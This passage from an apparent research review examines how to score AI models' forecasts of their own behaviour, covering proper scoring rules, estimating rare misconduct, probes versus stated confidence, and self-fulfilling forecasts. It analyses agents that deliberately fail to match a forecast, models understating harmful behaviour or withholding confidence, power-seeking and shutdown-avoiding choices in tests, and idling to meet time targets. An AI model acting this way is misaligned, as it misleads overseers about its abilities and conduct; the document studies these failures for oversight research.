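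Ferro and Stephenson recommend using these scores only after adjusting the warning threshold so that there are as many warnings as events. Finley's yes-or-no forecasts, which gave 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes, have no threshold to adjust, but probability forecasts do. Suppose an agent commits ten violations in 10,000 tasks, and six of them are among the ten tasks to which it gave the highest probabilities. If those ten tasks count as warnings, the hit rate is 60 per cent and the false alarm rate is 0.04 per cent, so the EDI is 0.88 and the SEDI is 0.89. But six hits out of ten are compatible with a true hit rate from about 26 to 88 per cent, so the EDI could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.97.

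Neither score has a value for the agent that never warns, because H and F are both zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. We can use the scores to compare agents that give some warnings, but not to evaluate a claim of "never".

### The penalty for a stated zero

The logarithmic score can evaluate such a claim. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives a violation a probability of p, the penalty is −log p if the violation happens and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Like the Brier score, it gives forecasters the best expected result when they state the probability they believe. But the two scores treat very low probabilities differently:

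| Stated chance of a violation | Brier penalty if it happens | Logarithmic penalty if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.2 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

When a violation happens, the Brier score penalises a forecaster who said 1 per cent almost as heavily as one who said zero, while the logarithmic penalty keeps growing as the stated chance falls. Suppose ten violations happen in 10,000 tasks. A forecaster who always says 1 in a million gets a Brier score only 0.1 per cent worse than one who always says 1 in 1,000, but a logarithmic score 75 per cent worse.

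The infinite penalty is reasonable if a forecast of zero means that a violation is impossible, but "0 per cent" may be 0.3 per cent rounded down. A single violation after a forecast of zero makes the average score infinite, however good the other forecasts were. This problem would arise often, because many of the self-forecasts in Blandfort and Pawar's study were exactly zero.

Researchers can replace a forecast of zero with a small number before scoring, but their choice sets the penalty, which is 5.3 for 0.5 per cent and 9.2 for 0.01 per cent. They should choose the number before seeing the outcomes. Asking for the expected number of violations in 100,000 tasks would also let the model state a rate below 1 per cent.

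### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasts only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts this way rewards forecasters who always predict calamity, even if their forecasts are poor.

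They simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and compared three forecasters:

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecast | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Best possible forecast plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The forecaster who added 2.5 every time was by far the worst overall but the best on the highest outcomes, because only a third of the variation was predictable. When the outcome was 2, for example, the best possible forecast averaged 0.67, while the exaggerated forecast averaged 3.17, which was slightly closer. When outcomes are highly predictable, the best forecaster overall is also the most accurate on extreme cases.

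The same problem arises in a milder form if a score merely gives violations extra weight. Suppose each violation counts w times as much as an uneventful task. A forecaster who believes the chance of a violation is p then gets the best expected Brier score by stating:

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If p is 1 in 1,000 and w is 100, the best answer is 9 per cent, or about 90 times what the forecaster believes. As w increases, the best answer approaches 100 per cent, which is also the best answer when only violations count.

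A review after an incident can easily overrate an agent that warns too often. Suppose two agents each commit ten violations in 10,000 tasks. If investigators check only whether each violation was preceded by a warning, an agent that warns before every task gets a perfect result. An agent that warned before only 20 tasks, including eight of the violations, looks worse, although an overseer could find those eight by checking 20 tasks instead of 10,000.

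Lerch and colleagues point out that grouping cases by outcome causes the problem, and that investigators can avoid it by grouping them by forecast. If a violation follows a forecast of 0.1 per cent, the investigators should find every task that received the same forecast and count the violations. One violation in 1,000 tasks would support the forecast, while 20 would be strong evidence against it. They can do this only if the developer has also kept the forecasts for tasks without violations. A forecast of exactly zero doesn't need this comparison, because a single violation proves it wrong.

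### Extrapolating from sampled outputs

An overseer can also estimate the risk of rare misconduct without asking the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of test prompts to predict how a model would behave on a much larger set. They started from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model misbehaves in a single response to it. A prompt can have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 even if the model has never misbehaved in response to it.

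The worst prompt in a large set is usually more dangerous than the worst in a small one. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to argue that −log[−log Q(n)] rises roughly linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extend it to larger n.

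For example, suppose Q(100) is 1 in a million and Q(1,000) is 1 in 10,000. A tenfold increase in prompts has reduced −log Q(n) by a third. Without having seen a violation, the overseer can predict that if the pattern continues, Q(10,000) will be about 1 in 460 and Q(100,000) about 1 in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been wrong by many orders of magnitude. These tests mostly measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which can be extremely small. In a smaller test that sampled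 whole responses, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

They also predicted how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown under different developer instructions. For the worst instructions in the larger set, the predictions were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the bad option more likely than not. The questions were invented and multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to an agent acting freely.

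### More efficient estimates of rare behaviour

Measuring a very low elicitation probability by ordinary sampling takes thousands of responses per prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to reduce this number. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each response by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. If half the altered model's responses are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely than the altered model to produce each harmful response, the estimate is 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

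They also found that sampling one response per prompt can miss most of the prompts that sometimes produce harmful responses. Olmo-3-7B responded harmfully to 0.3 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, and at least once to 17.9 per cent when it answered each 10,000 times.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's responses. Their method moves towards more extreme behaviour in steps and multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so three steps that each keep the most extreme tenth of cases reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They applied it to excessively long and repetitive responses, not to misconduct. They warn that the results don't estimate how often a behaviour will occur in real use, because an artificial process generates the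 prompts.

OpenAI uses more realistic prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes conversations between users and an earlier model and has a new model write the next response. For GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted whether a kind of undesired behaviour would become more or less common in 92 per cent of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But Eshra and colleagues point out that the method is less informative about very rare events, because even a large sample of conversations may contain none.

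### A baseline for the model's own claim

These extrapolation methods provide a baseline that is harder to beat than the base rate, which is zero whenever a test finds no violations. A researcher could ask a model how likely it would be to break a rule on the worst of 100,000 prompts, make the same prediction by extrapolating from 1,000 prompts, and then measure the true value. The self-forecast would add something only if it was more accurate than the extrapolation, or if combining the two was. Jones and colleagues did not ask the models to forecast themselves, so their results don't show whether self-forecasts or extrapolations are more accurate.

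Models tend to understate their own harmful behaviour, but extrapolation relies on how the model responds to prompts, so a flattering self-description can't bias it directly. If the highest elicitation probabilities rise quickly with the number of prompts, extrapolation can also cast doubt on a model's claim that it would never misbehave, even before any violation has happened.

Self-forecasts might do better when the prompts change. Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but small differences can have large effects. Angell and colleagues found that rewording one request raised the chance of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19 per cent. They could still predict the highest risk among new prompts, but the new prompts were mostly other rewordings of requests in the test set. A self-forecast would be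 valuable if the model could recognise that a new kind of prompt was about to change its usual behaviour. It could also help with tasks that take hours, where collecting thousands of samples would be too expensive.

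## Whether the model reports what it expects

Suppose a model fails half its tasks but always forecasts a 90 per cent chance of success. It may have no better estimate, or its internal activity may carry an estimate near 50 per cent that never appears in its answer. The Brier score is the same in both cases, but fixing the first means giving the model better information about itself, while fixing the second means getting it to report the information it already has.

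Murphy used the term "consistency" for the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. *Forecast verification* describes this judgement as the forecaster's best, given what he or she knows, so a forecast can be perfectly consistent and still badly wrong.

### Why weather forecasters depart from their judgement

Meteorologists call a difference between a forecaster's judgement and their forecast "hedging". Jolliffe explains in *Playing the score* that Murphy used the word for any such difference, including a forecast that is more definite than the forecaster's real view. This is broader than the everyday sense, in which hedging makes a statement less definite.

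Some forecasters hedge because of their audience. Murphy and Winkler's *Probability Forecasts* (1974) reported a survey of 689 forecasters at the US National Weather Service, about half of whom said that their impressions of how the public understood rain probabilities affected the numbers they gave. Some moved their forecasts towards a plain yes or no, and others towards the long-run average.

The required format can also force forecasters to report something different from what they expect. Murphy observed in *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events* that forecasters usually had to give yes-or-no forecasts of rare and severe weather. He argued that this served neither forecasters nor users well, and that such forecasts should be expressed as probabilities.

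The scoring system can also lead a model to report something other than what it expects. Jolliffe quotes a 1967 article by Murphy and Epstein, which says that forecasters should report their true beliefs, and also that forecasters who are scored should be expected to hedge if it improves their score. These statements are compatible only if hedging cannot improve the score.

Hedging can damage forecasts in ways that recalibration cannot fully repair. Suppose a reliable forecaster judges the chance of rain to be 10 per cent on 100 days and 40 per cent on another 100. Reporting those judgements would give a Brier score of 0.165. Reporting zero on all 200 days, because rain is always less likely than not, worsens the score to 0.25. Someone who knew about this habit could recalibrate every zero to 25 per cent and improve the score to 0.1875, but could not recover the difference between the two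 groups of days. The forecasts would also be less useful to a farmer who wants to cover a crop whenever the chance of rain is above 30 per cent, because the farmer would never cover it. A forecaster who always added ten percentage points would do less harm, because recalibration can undo a constant shift.

*Forecast verification* accepts that deliberate overforecasting may be justified when missing an event has serious consequences, as with fog at an airport. But an airport given the forecaster's honest probability can get the same protection by acting even when that probability is low, and users with less to lose still get an accurate number.

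### Why a proper score rewards an honest report

A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p and reports c. The squared error will be (1 − c)² if the event happens and c² if it doesn't, so the expected Brier loss is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p − 2pc + c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

As in Hathidara's reward for accurate confidence, the report affects only (c − p)², so the expected loss is lowest when c equals p.

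The absolute error, |c − x|, looks like a reasonable alternative, but its expected value is:

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c

If p is above 0.5, this falls steadily as c rises, so the best report is always 1. These are the expected losses for a forecaster who believes 0.6:

| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
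| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, give a test that works for other scores. Suppose a forecaster expects an event with probability p and reports c. Let A(c) be the penalty if the event doesn't happen and B(c) the penalty if it does. The slope of the expected penalty, (1 − p)A′(c) + pB′(c), has to be zero at c = p for every p. For the logarithmic score, the slope is (1 − p)/(1 − c) − p/c, which is zero only when c equals p. For the absolute error, the slope is 1 − 2p whatever the forecaster reports, so it fails the test.

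The Brier skill score isn't strictly proper when the base rate comes from the same cases as the forecasts, because the outcomes then change the baseline as well as the errors. The problem disappears in large samples, and researchers can avoid it by taking the base rate from earlier cases.

### When the forecaster doesn't care about the score

The proof assumes that the forecaster wants a good score and that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The first assumption often fails for models. If a researcher calculated the Brier score after the experiment, the score did not influence what the model reported.

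Training a model on a score can make the score influence its forecasts, but other rewards may compete with it, as the spread term did in Hathidara's experiments. For example, suppose a model scored with the Brier score also received a bonus of 0.2 × c for sounding confident, where c is the probability it states. It would maximise its expected reward by adding 10 percentage points to every probability up to 0.9. The total reward would not be proper, even though the Brier score is.

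In *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, Bröcker and Smith (2006) argue for proper scores without appealing to the forecaster's motives. An improper score can rank a wrong forecast above the probabilities that produced the outcomes. If a model succeeds 60 per cent of the time, absolute error favours a forecast of 100 per cent over one of 60. Researchers should therefore use proper scores even for models that have no stake in their scores. But the Brier score compares a model's report with the outcome, not with the model's judgement, so a good score is evidence of quality but not of consistency.

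### Finding a judgement to compare with the report

Murphy and Winkler could ask forecasters in a questionnaire how their official forecasts differed from their judgements. A model's answer to that question would be another statement that could be biased in the same ways as its forecast.

A model may also have no single judgement of its chance of success. It could hold relevant information in several places without ever combining it, and could produce a number only because someone asked for one. Researchers have used four substitutes for such a judgement: a probe of the model's activations, agreement between repeated samples, choices that depend on the model's confidence, and answers to the same question in another form.

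### A probe of the model's activations

Xi, Zhang and colleagues compared a probe with the stated confidence of two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (September 2026). Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets, ten times per question. Each time, it reasoned in writing, then gave a short answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.

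The probe used the activations between the reasoning and the answer to predict whether the answer would be right. The researchers had trained it on about 10,000 of the model's responses to other TriviaQA questions, but not on any responses to questions from the other three sets.

| Model | Questions | Reliability term, stated | Reliability term, probe | Resolution, stated | Resolution, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
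| Qwen | TriviaQA | 0.052 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.116 |
| Qwen | EntityQuestions | 0.297 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.098 |
| Qwen | NQ-open | 0.207 | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.077 |
| Qwen | SimpleQA | 0.480 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Ministral | TriviaQA | 0.068 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.112 |
| Ministral | EntityQuestions | 0.413 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.075 |
| Ministral | NQ-open | 0.268 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.066 |
| Ministral | SimpleQA | 0.612 | 0.058 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

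The probe had a much smaller reliability term and higher resolution than the stated confidence in all eight comparisons. Its reliability term was close to zero on TriviaQA and EntityQuestions. Recalibration couldn't give the stated confidence the resolution it lacked. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the stated confidence had about half the probe's resolution.

Some responses contained no usable confidence score, including 28 per cent of Qwen's on NQ-open. The probe kept its advantage when the researchers included only questions where every method had enough valid scores.

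The probe was much less successful on SimpleQA, where the models got only 6 or 7 per cent of answers right. Its Brier scores were 0.076 for Qwen and 0.116 for Ministral, both worse than the score of about 0.06 from always forecasting the base rate. The probe had learned from a set where most answers were right, so the probabilities it gave on SimpleQA were too high.

It's also unclear whether a probe measures the model's judgement. Training the probe selects whatever pattern in the activations best predicts correct answers, even if the model doesn't use it. For instance, the activations might show that a question concerns an obscure person, and the probe could learn that answers to such questions are usually wrong. Consistent with this, the probe mostly separated questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't. When distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question,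 its AUROC was only about 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral.

### Agreement between repeated samples

When a model is asked the same question repeatedly, agreement among its answers suggests that it is confident. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence. But agreement can understate accuracy. Xi and colleagues looked at the 13 per cent of questions where the probe's estimate was far above the share of samples that gave the same answer. On those questions, that share was 38 percentage points below the model's actual accuracy.

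Repeated trials measure how a model behaves rather than what it expects to do. A model that refuses ten times out of ten might still expect to comply, so comparing its forecast with those refusals tests how well the forecast matches its behaviour (quality), not whether the forecast matches what the model expects (consistency).

A researcher could ask the model for the same forecast several times instead of repeating the behaviour. If every forecast is about 60 per cent, the model's answer is at least stable. If half are 90 per cent and half are 30 per cent, the average is still 60 per cent, but there is little reason to call that the model's judgement.

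### Choices that depend on confidence

Psychologists test whether animals can monitor their own uncertainty by letting them skip difficult trials. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this idea for language models in two games that don't require the model to state its confidence.

In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate. Its goal is to maximise the team's correct answers, and it has already been shown how well the teammate did on similar questions. If the teammate is right 60 per cent of the time, the model should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is lower.

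Ackerman gave 17 models graduate-level science questions and obscure factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. He had already tested the models on the same questions alone, so he could check whether they delegated the ones they had got wrong when they had a teammate. He controlled for simple cues such as a question's topic and length.

Many of the models were more likely to delegate questions they had earlier got wrong, but the effect was weak. The highest partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer was 0.3. Correctness is an imperfect measure of confidence, so for some models Ackerman also used the entropy of the answer probabilities, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several options. The highest partial correlation between entropy and the decision was nearly 0.5.

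Whether a model delegates a question depends on its preferences as well as its confidence. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models nearly always favoured answering the questions themselves. Some also relied on misleading cues. For example, they delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate were more accurate together than either would have been alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

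Researchers could also use the game to estimate a model's confidence more precisely. If a model answers when its teammate is right 50 per cent of the time and delegates when the teammate is right 70 per cent of the time, its choices imply a confidence between 50 and 70 per cent. Researchers would first have to correct for any general reluctance to delegate, or the estimate would be too high.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed the model a question from the earlier test, told it that its previous answer was wrong, and asked for a different one. The model couldn't see its previous answer, so it had to work out what it would have said and avoid it. For comparison, he told it in another version that its answer had been lost and asked it to choose again. The score was:

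Normalised lift = (change rate in game − change rate in comparison) / (1 − change rate in comparison)

If a model changes its answer 40 per cent of the time in the game and 10 per cent in the comparison, its lift is 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33. Many models had a positive lift, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

A model could also change its answers by guessing, by picking implausible options or by answering more randomly. Ackerman tested these explanations on models that provide output probabilities. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these explanations could account for. All the models he tested are now old, but the newer ones among them generally did better in both games, so current models may do better still.

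### The same question in another form

If a model has a single judgement, different ways of asking for it should give compatible answers. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the labels and numbers had a correlation of only 0.13, which is hard to reconcile with one underlying probability.

Xi and colleagues checked whether Qwen's confidence in mutually exclusive answers was consistent with the rules of probability. Its confidence levels should have added up to no more than 1, but their total was above 2 for a third of the questions. Self-forecasts could be checked in a similar way by asking a model for its chance of finishing a task and, in a fresh session, its chance of failing. Replies of 90 and 40 per cent would be inconsistent because they add up to more than 100 per cent.

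Passing such a check is weaker evidence than failing it. When Xi and colleagues changed the order of the options in multiple-choice questions, Qwen's stated confidence typically moved by about 2 percentage points, compared with 5 for the probe. The stated confidence was stable mainly because it was near 90 per cent for almost every answer.

Training can also lead a model to state conflicting confidence levels in one response. ConfTuner, an existing method that Xi and colleagues tested, uses a form of the Brier score, a proper score, to train only the final confidence number. About 22 per cent of responses also included a confidence number in the written reasoning. In 28 per cent of these, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points after ConfTuner's training, compared with 0.5 per cent for the original model. The final number still improved, and ConfTuner had the best Brier score of the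 methods tested on the three sets of questions outside its training data.

### Two explanations for a gap

When a probe predicts success better than the model's own statement does, the model may be withholding information. That means it can use the information, including in its statements, but gives a different number because of how it was trained or what the situation rewards. This needn't involve a conscious lie. The weather forecasters who adjusted their numbers for the public did something similar. Withholding is most plausible for misconduct, where models give more flattering forecasts about themselves than about AI agents in general.

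The other explanation is that the information is present in the activations but the model doesn't use it in its answer. A probe is trained to find that information using thousands of labelled examples, while ordinary training may never have taught the model to express it as a number. Xi and colleagues note that training that rewards only correct answers gives no direct reward for accurate confidence.

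Their results on factual questions fit this explanation better. The original models' reasoning and final numbers almost always agreed, so there was little sign that the models reached one estimate in their reasoning and gave the user another. They also cite Kumaran (2026), which found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will submit an answer or abstain much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If a model were withholding a more accurate estimate, its choices should follow that estimate instead of the stated one.

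Xi and colleagues also trained models to state the probe's estimate. They took Qwen's own responses, replaced the stated confidence with the probe's estimate, and fine-tuned an earlier version of the model on them. On the three sets of questions outside the training data, expected calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.113. When they fine-tuned the original reasoning model instead, it fell to 0.135. Training on the same responses with the original numbers left it at 0.522. A model can therefore learn to report much of what the probe detects, but these results don't show why it didn't do so before. The training could have created a missing link between what the probe detects and what the model reports, or reduced a tendency to overstate confidence.

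### Evidence that would separate them

Stronger evidence would come from changing one thing at a time and comparing the model's statements, its choices and the probe:

| Test | If the model withholds the information | If the information doesn't reach the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the advantage of a flattering forecast | The statement moves towards the probe | The statement barely changes |
| Offer a choice that depends on the chance of success | The choice follows the probe | The choice doesn't follow the probe |
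| Alter the activations that the probe uses | The choice changes | Neither choice nor statement changes |

No single test is enough. A model's choices could follow the probe because the information reaches its decisions but can't reach its statements. That would look like withholding, but changing the incentives wouldn't change the statements. A new incentive could also lower every forecast by the same amount, which might bring an overconfident model's average closer to the probe's without revealing anything. Researchers should therefore check whether resolution rises as well as whether the average moves.

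Ackerman didn't compare the models' choices with a probe or with stated confidence, and Xi and colleagues studied confidence in answers, not forecasts of conduct. The same tests would be harder for rare misconduct, because a probe needs examples of the event. The training data for Qwen's probe included about 2,600 wrong answers, whereas an agent that breaks a rule on one task in 1,000 would provide only about ten violations in 10,000 tasks. Researchers could provoke more violations in artificial scenarios, but a probe trained on those might fail in real use, just as Xi and colleagues' probe failed when the questions became much harder.

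## Forecasts the model can make come true

A model that forecasts its own behaviour also produces that behaviour, so it can sometimes make its forecast come true, unlike a meteorologist forecasting rain. Such a forecast may be performative, meaning that it changes the chance of the event it describes. Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

Suppose an agent has a 60 per cent chance of success at every task it attempts. If it forecasts 60 per cent and tries its best, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it forecasts zero and then fails on purpose, its score is a perfect 0. An agent whose tasks vary in difficulty could make this less obvious by forecasting success on the easy ones and failure on the rest, which it would then fail deliberately. It would have perfect reliability, the maximum resolution and a skill of 1. Nobody could tell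 it from an agent with perfect self-knowledge by its forecasts and outcomes alone. An overseer would have to notice that it succeeds less often than when nobody asks for a forecast.

An agent gains from predicting failure and then failing on purpose only if something rewards accurate forecasts, and a reward for success reduces the incentive. Suppose training gives a reward of s for success, plus 1 minus the squared error of the forecast. An agent whose chance of success is p expects a reward of sp + 1 − p(1 − p) if it tries its best and forecasts honestly, and exactly 1 if it announces failure and fails. Deliberate failure earns more only if s is less than 1 − p, which is impossible if s is at least 1. In Hathidara's live experiment, rewarding accurate confidence left the agent's success rate at about 20 per cent, so there was no sign that it had learned to fail on purpose.

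### Forecasts, promises and targets

"I'll finish in 20 minutes" could be a forecast, a promise or a target. A forecast states what the model expects to happen, a promise creates an obligation to someone else, and a target is a result the model works towards. If the model finishes in 20 minutes, it has forecast correctly, kept its promise or met its target. But it could keep the promise or meet the target without having known how long the task would take.

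A promise also differs from a forecast because the person who received it can cancel it. If a model promises to finish by noon and the user then says there is no hurry, the model no longer has to meet that deadline, but a forecast that it will finish by noon is still right or wrong. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that models often handle cancellations wrongly in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept promises that the recipient had cancelled, while larger ones dropped promises when anyone told them to.

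A promise is also empty if the model can't carry it out. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run again, four small models promised something impossible, or claimed to have already done it, in 45.9 per cent of replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 per cent. A developer can detect an empty promise immediately by checking which tools the model has, but can check a forecast only after the event.

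An overseer may welcome a forecast that works as a promise, as when saying "I won't use the forbidden tool" makes a model less likely to use it. But the forecast's accuracy is then weak evidence of self-knowledge, and it doesn't show how the model behaves when it hasn't been asked for a forecast.

### Forecasts that remain true once announced

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, analyse forecasters who try to maximise their score and know how their forecasts affect events. Let f(p) be the chance of the event after the forecaster announces a probability of p. A fixed point is a forecast that is accurate once announced, so f(p) = p.

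For example, suppose that an agent tries harder after a confident forecast, so that announcing p gives it this chance of success:

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p

The fixed point is 0.2 / 0.6, or 1/3. If the agent announces a one-in-three chance, it succeeds one time in three. But its expected Brier loss for any announcement is:

f(p)(1 − p)² + [1 − f(p)]p² = 0.2 + 0.2p²

This is lowest when p is zero, so the agent gets its best score by announcing that it has no chance, although it then succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The loss is the sum of the squared gap between forecast and success rate and the uncertainty that remains:

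| Announced chance | Actual chance | Squared gap | Remaining uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.026 | 0.246 | 0.272 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |

Announcing zero instead of 1/3 adds 0.040 to the agent's loss through inaccuracy but removes 0.062 by making the outcome more predictable. The agent also succeeds less often.

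An overseer with enough records would see that success follows a forecast of zero 20 per cent of the time. But announcing 20 per cent instead would raise the success rate to 28 per cent. Announcing 28 per cent would raise it to 31 per cent, and further corrections would bring it closer and closer to the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods of this kind, which treat the latest outcomes as given and fit the next forecast to them, can lead to fixed points.

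They also prove that every strictly proper score, not only the Brier score, has cases where the only fixed point isn't the best report, and that under fairly mild assumptions about f, the best report is almost never a fixed point. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the error of the best report is at most the steepest slope of f multiplied by the report's distance from 0.5. In the example, this limit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which equals the actual error. If the steepest slope were 0.05, the error would be at most 2.5 percentage points, so a forecast's effect on the outcome does little harm when it is weak.

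Special scores can make the error as small as desired when there are only two outcomes. But they do this by penalising the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, which would make them hard to use in practice. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can keep the error arbitrarily small in every case.

Some situations have several fixed points. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely her company is to succeed. Investors and staff react to the answer, so forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent would each come true. The AI could honestly give any of the three, but its choice would help decide the company's future. Heitzig proposes that the AI instead report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed mathematical rule. Such a forecast would be harder to verify, because the Brier score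 needs a single probability.

### Forecasting a runtime and working to one

Agents can partly control how long they work, so runtime is a good test of the difference between forecasts and targets. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to forecast their runtimes on their set of 222 tasks and, in separate runs, to work for a set time. Each task had three requested times, usually increasing fourfold at each step, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Agents could stop early or run over.

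They summarised the errors with a geometric mean:

Typical factor = exp[average of |log(forecast / runtime)|]

For requested times, the request takes the place of the forecast.

| Agent | Typical factor, forecasts | Typical factor, requested times | Runs within 5% of request | Increase in runtime for a request 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.86 | 4% | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.8 | 1.77 | 39% | 5.0 times |
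| GPT-6 Astra | 2.9 | 1.18 | 63% | 12.1 times |

Astra was much better at working for a requested time than at forecasting how long it would take. Fable had the most accurate forecasts but was the worst at keeping to a requested time, because it mostly worked for as long as the task needed. It ran over on 79 per cent of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89 per cent of the longest. The difference between Fable and Astra remained large when each ran in the other's software.

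Astra didn't always work for the whole period when it finished on time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify, the agent went to sleep after it appeared to have finished, and in 74 it rechecked earlier work. Sleeping was more common among on-time runs on practical tasks such as coding, at 14 of 49. Astra worked about 12 times as long on its longest request as on its shortest, but scored higher for only 23 per cent of tasks.

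### Checking forecasts of amounts

A typical factor doesn't show whether forecasts are too long or whether they distinguish long tasks from short ones. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko separate these by fitting a line to the logarithms of the forecasts and the runtimes:

log(forecast) = a + b × log(runtime)

The slope, b, is 1 if forecasts rise in proportion to runtimes and 0 if they don't change with runtime. With a slope of 0.5, a task that takes 100 times as long gets a forecast only 10 times as long. Forecasts with a slope of 1 can still be inaccurate, as when an agent always forecasts twice the true runtime. The average ratio of forecast to runtime measures that bias.

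| Agent | Slope (95% interval) | Average forecast / runtime | Forecasts that were too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.89 (0.78 to 0.99) | 1.3 | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.89 (0.78 to 1.01) | about 3 | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.12 (0.97 to 1.29) | 1.4 | 66% |

All three slopes are close to 1, so the agents had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. Sol's larger error comes mainly from its bias, which an overseer could correct by dividing its forecasts by three. If the errors are roughly log-normal, removing each agent's average bias would leave typical errors of a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8, so Sol would be about as accurate as the other two. These errors would still be large, though some of them reflect variation between runs, which also tends to push the measured slope towards zero.

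An agent can seem accurate just because its usual guess is close to its average runtime. In an earlier test on reimplementing programs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus wasn't much better at telling tasks apart, as the slopes were only 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. But Opus took 85 minutes on average, so 64 per cent of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, and only 1 per cent of its forecasts were that close.

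Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found a similar contrast on 68 tasks that took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's forecasts were typically six times too long, but they correlated with the true times at 0.55. Qwen3-8B's median forecast was 78 per cent of the true time, but its forecasts did not correlate significantly with the true times. GPT-5's forecasts were therefore more informative, despite their much larger bias.

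### When a forecast becomes a target

If Astra treated its own forecast as a requested time, its typical error could fall from a factor of 2.9 to about 1.2 without Astra getting any better at predicting how long tasks take. For example, it could forecast 30 minutes for a ten-minute task, finish the work and sleep for the other 20 minutes.

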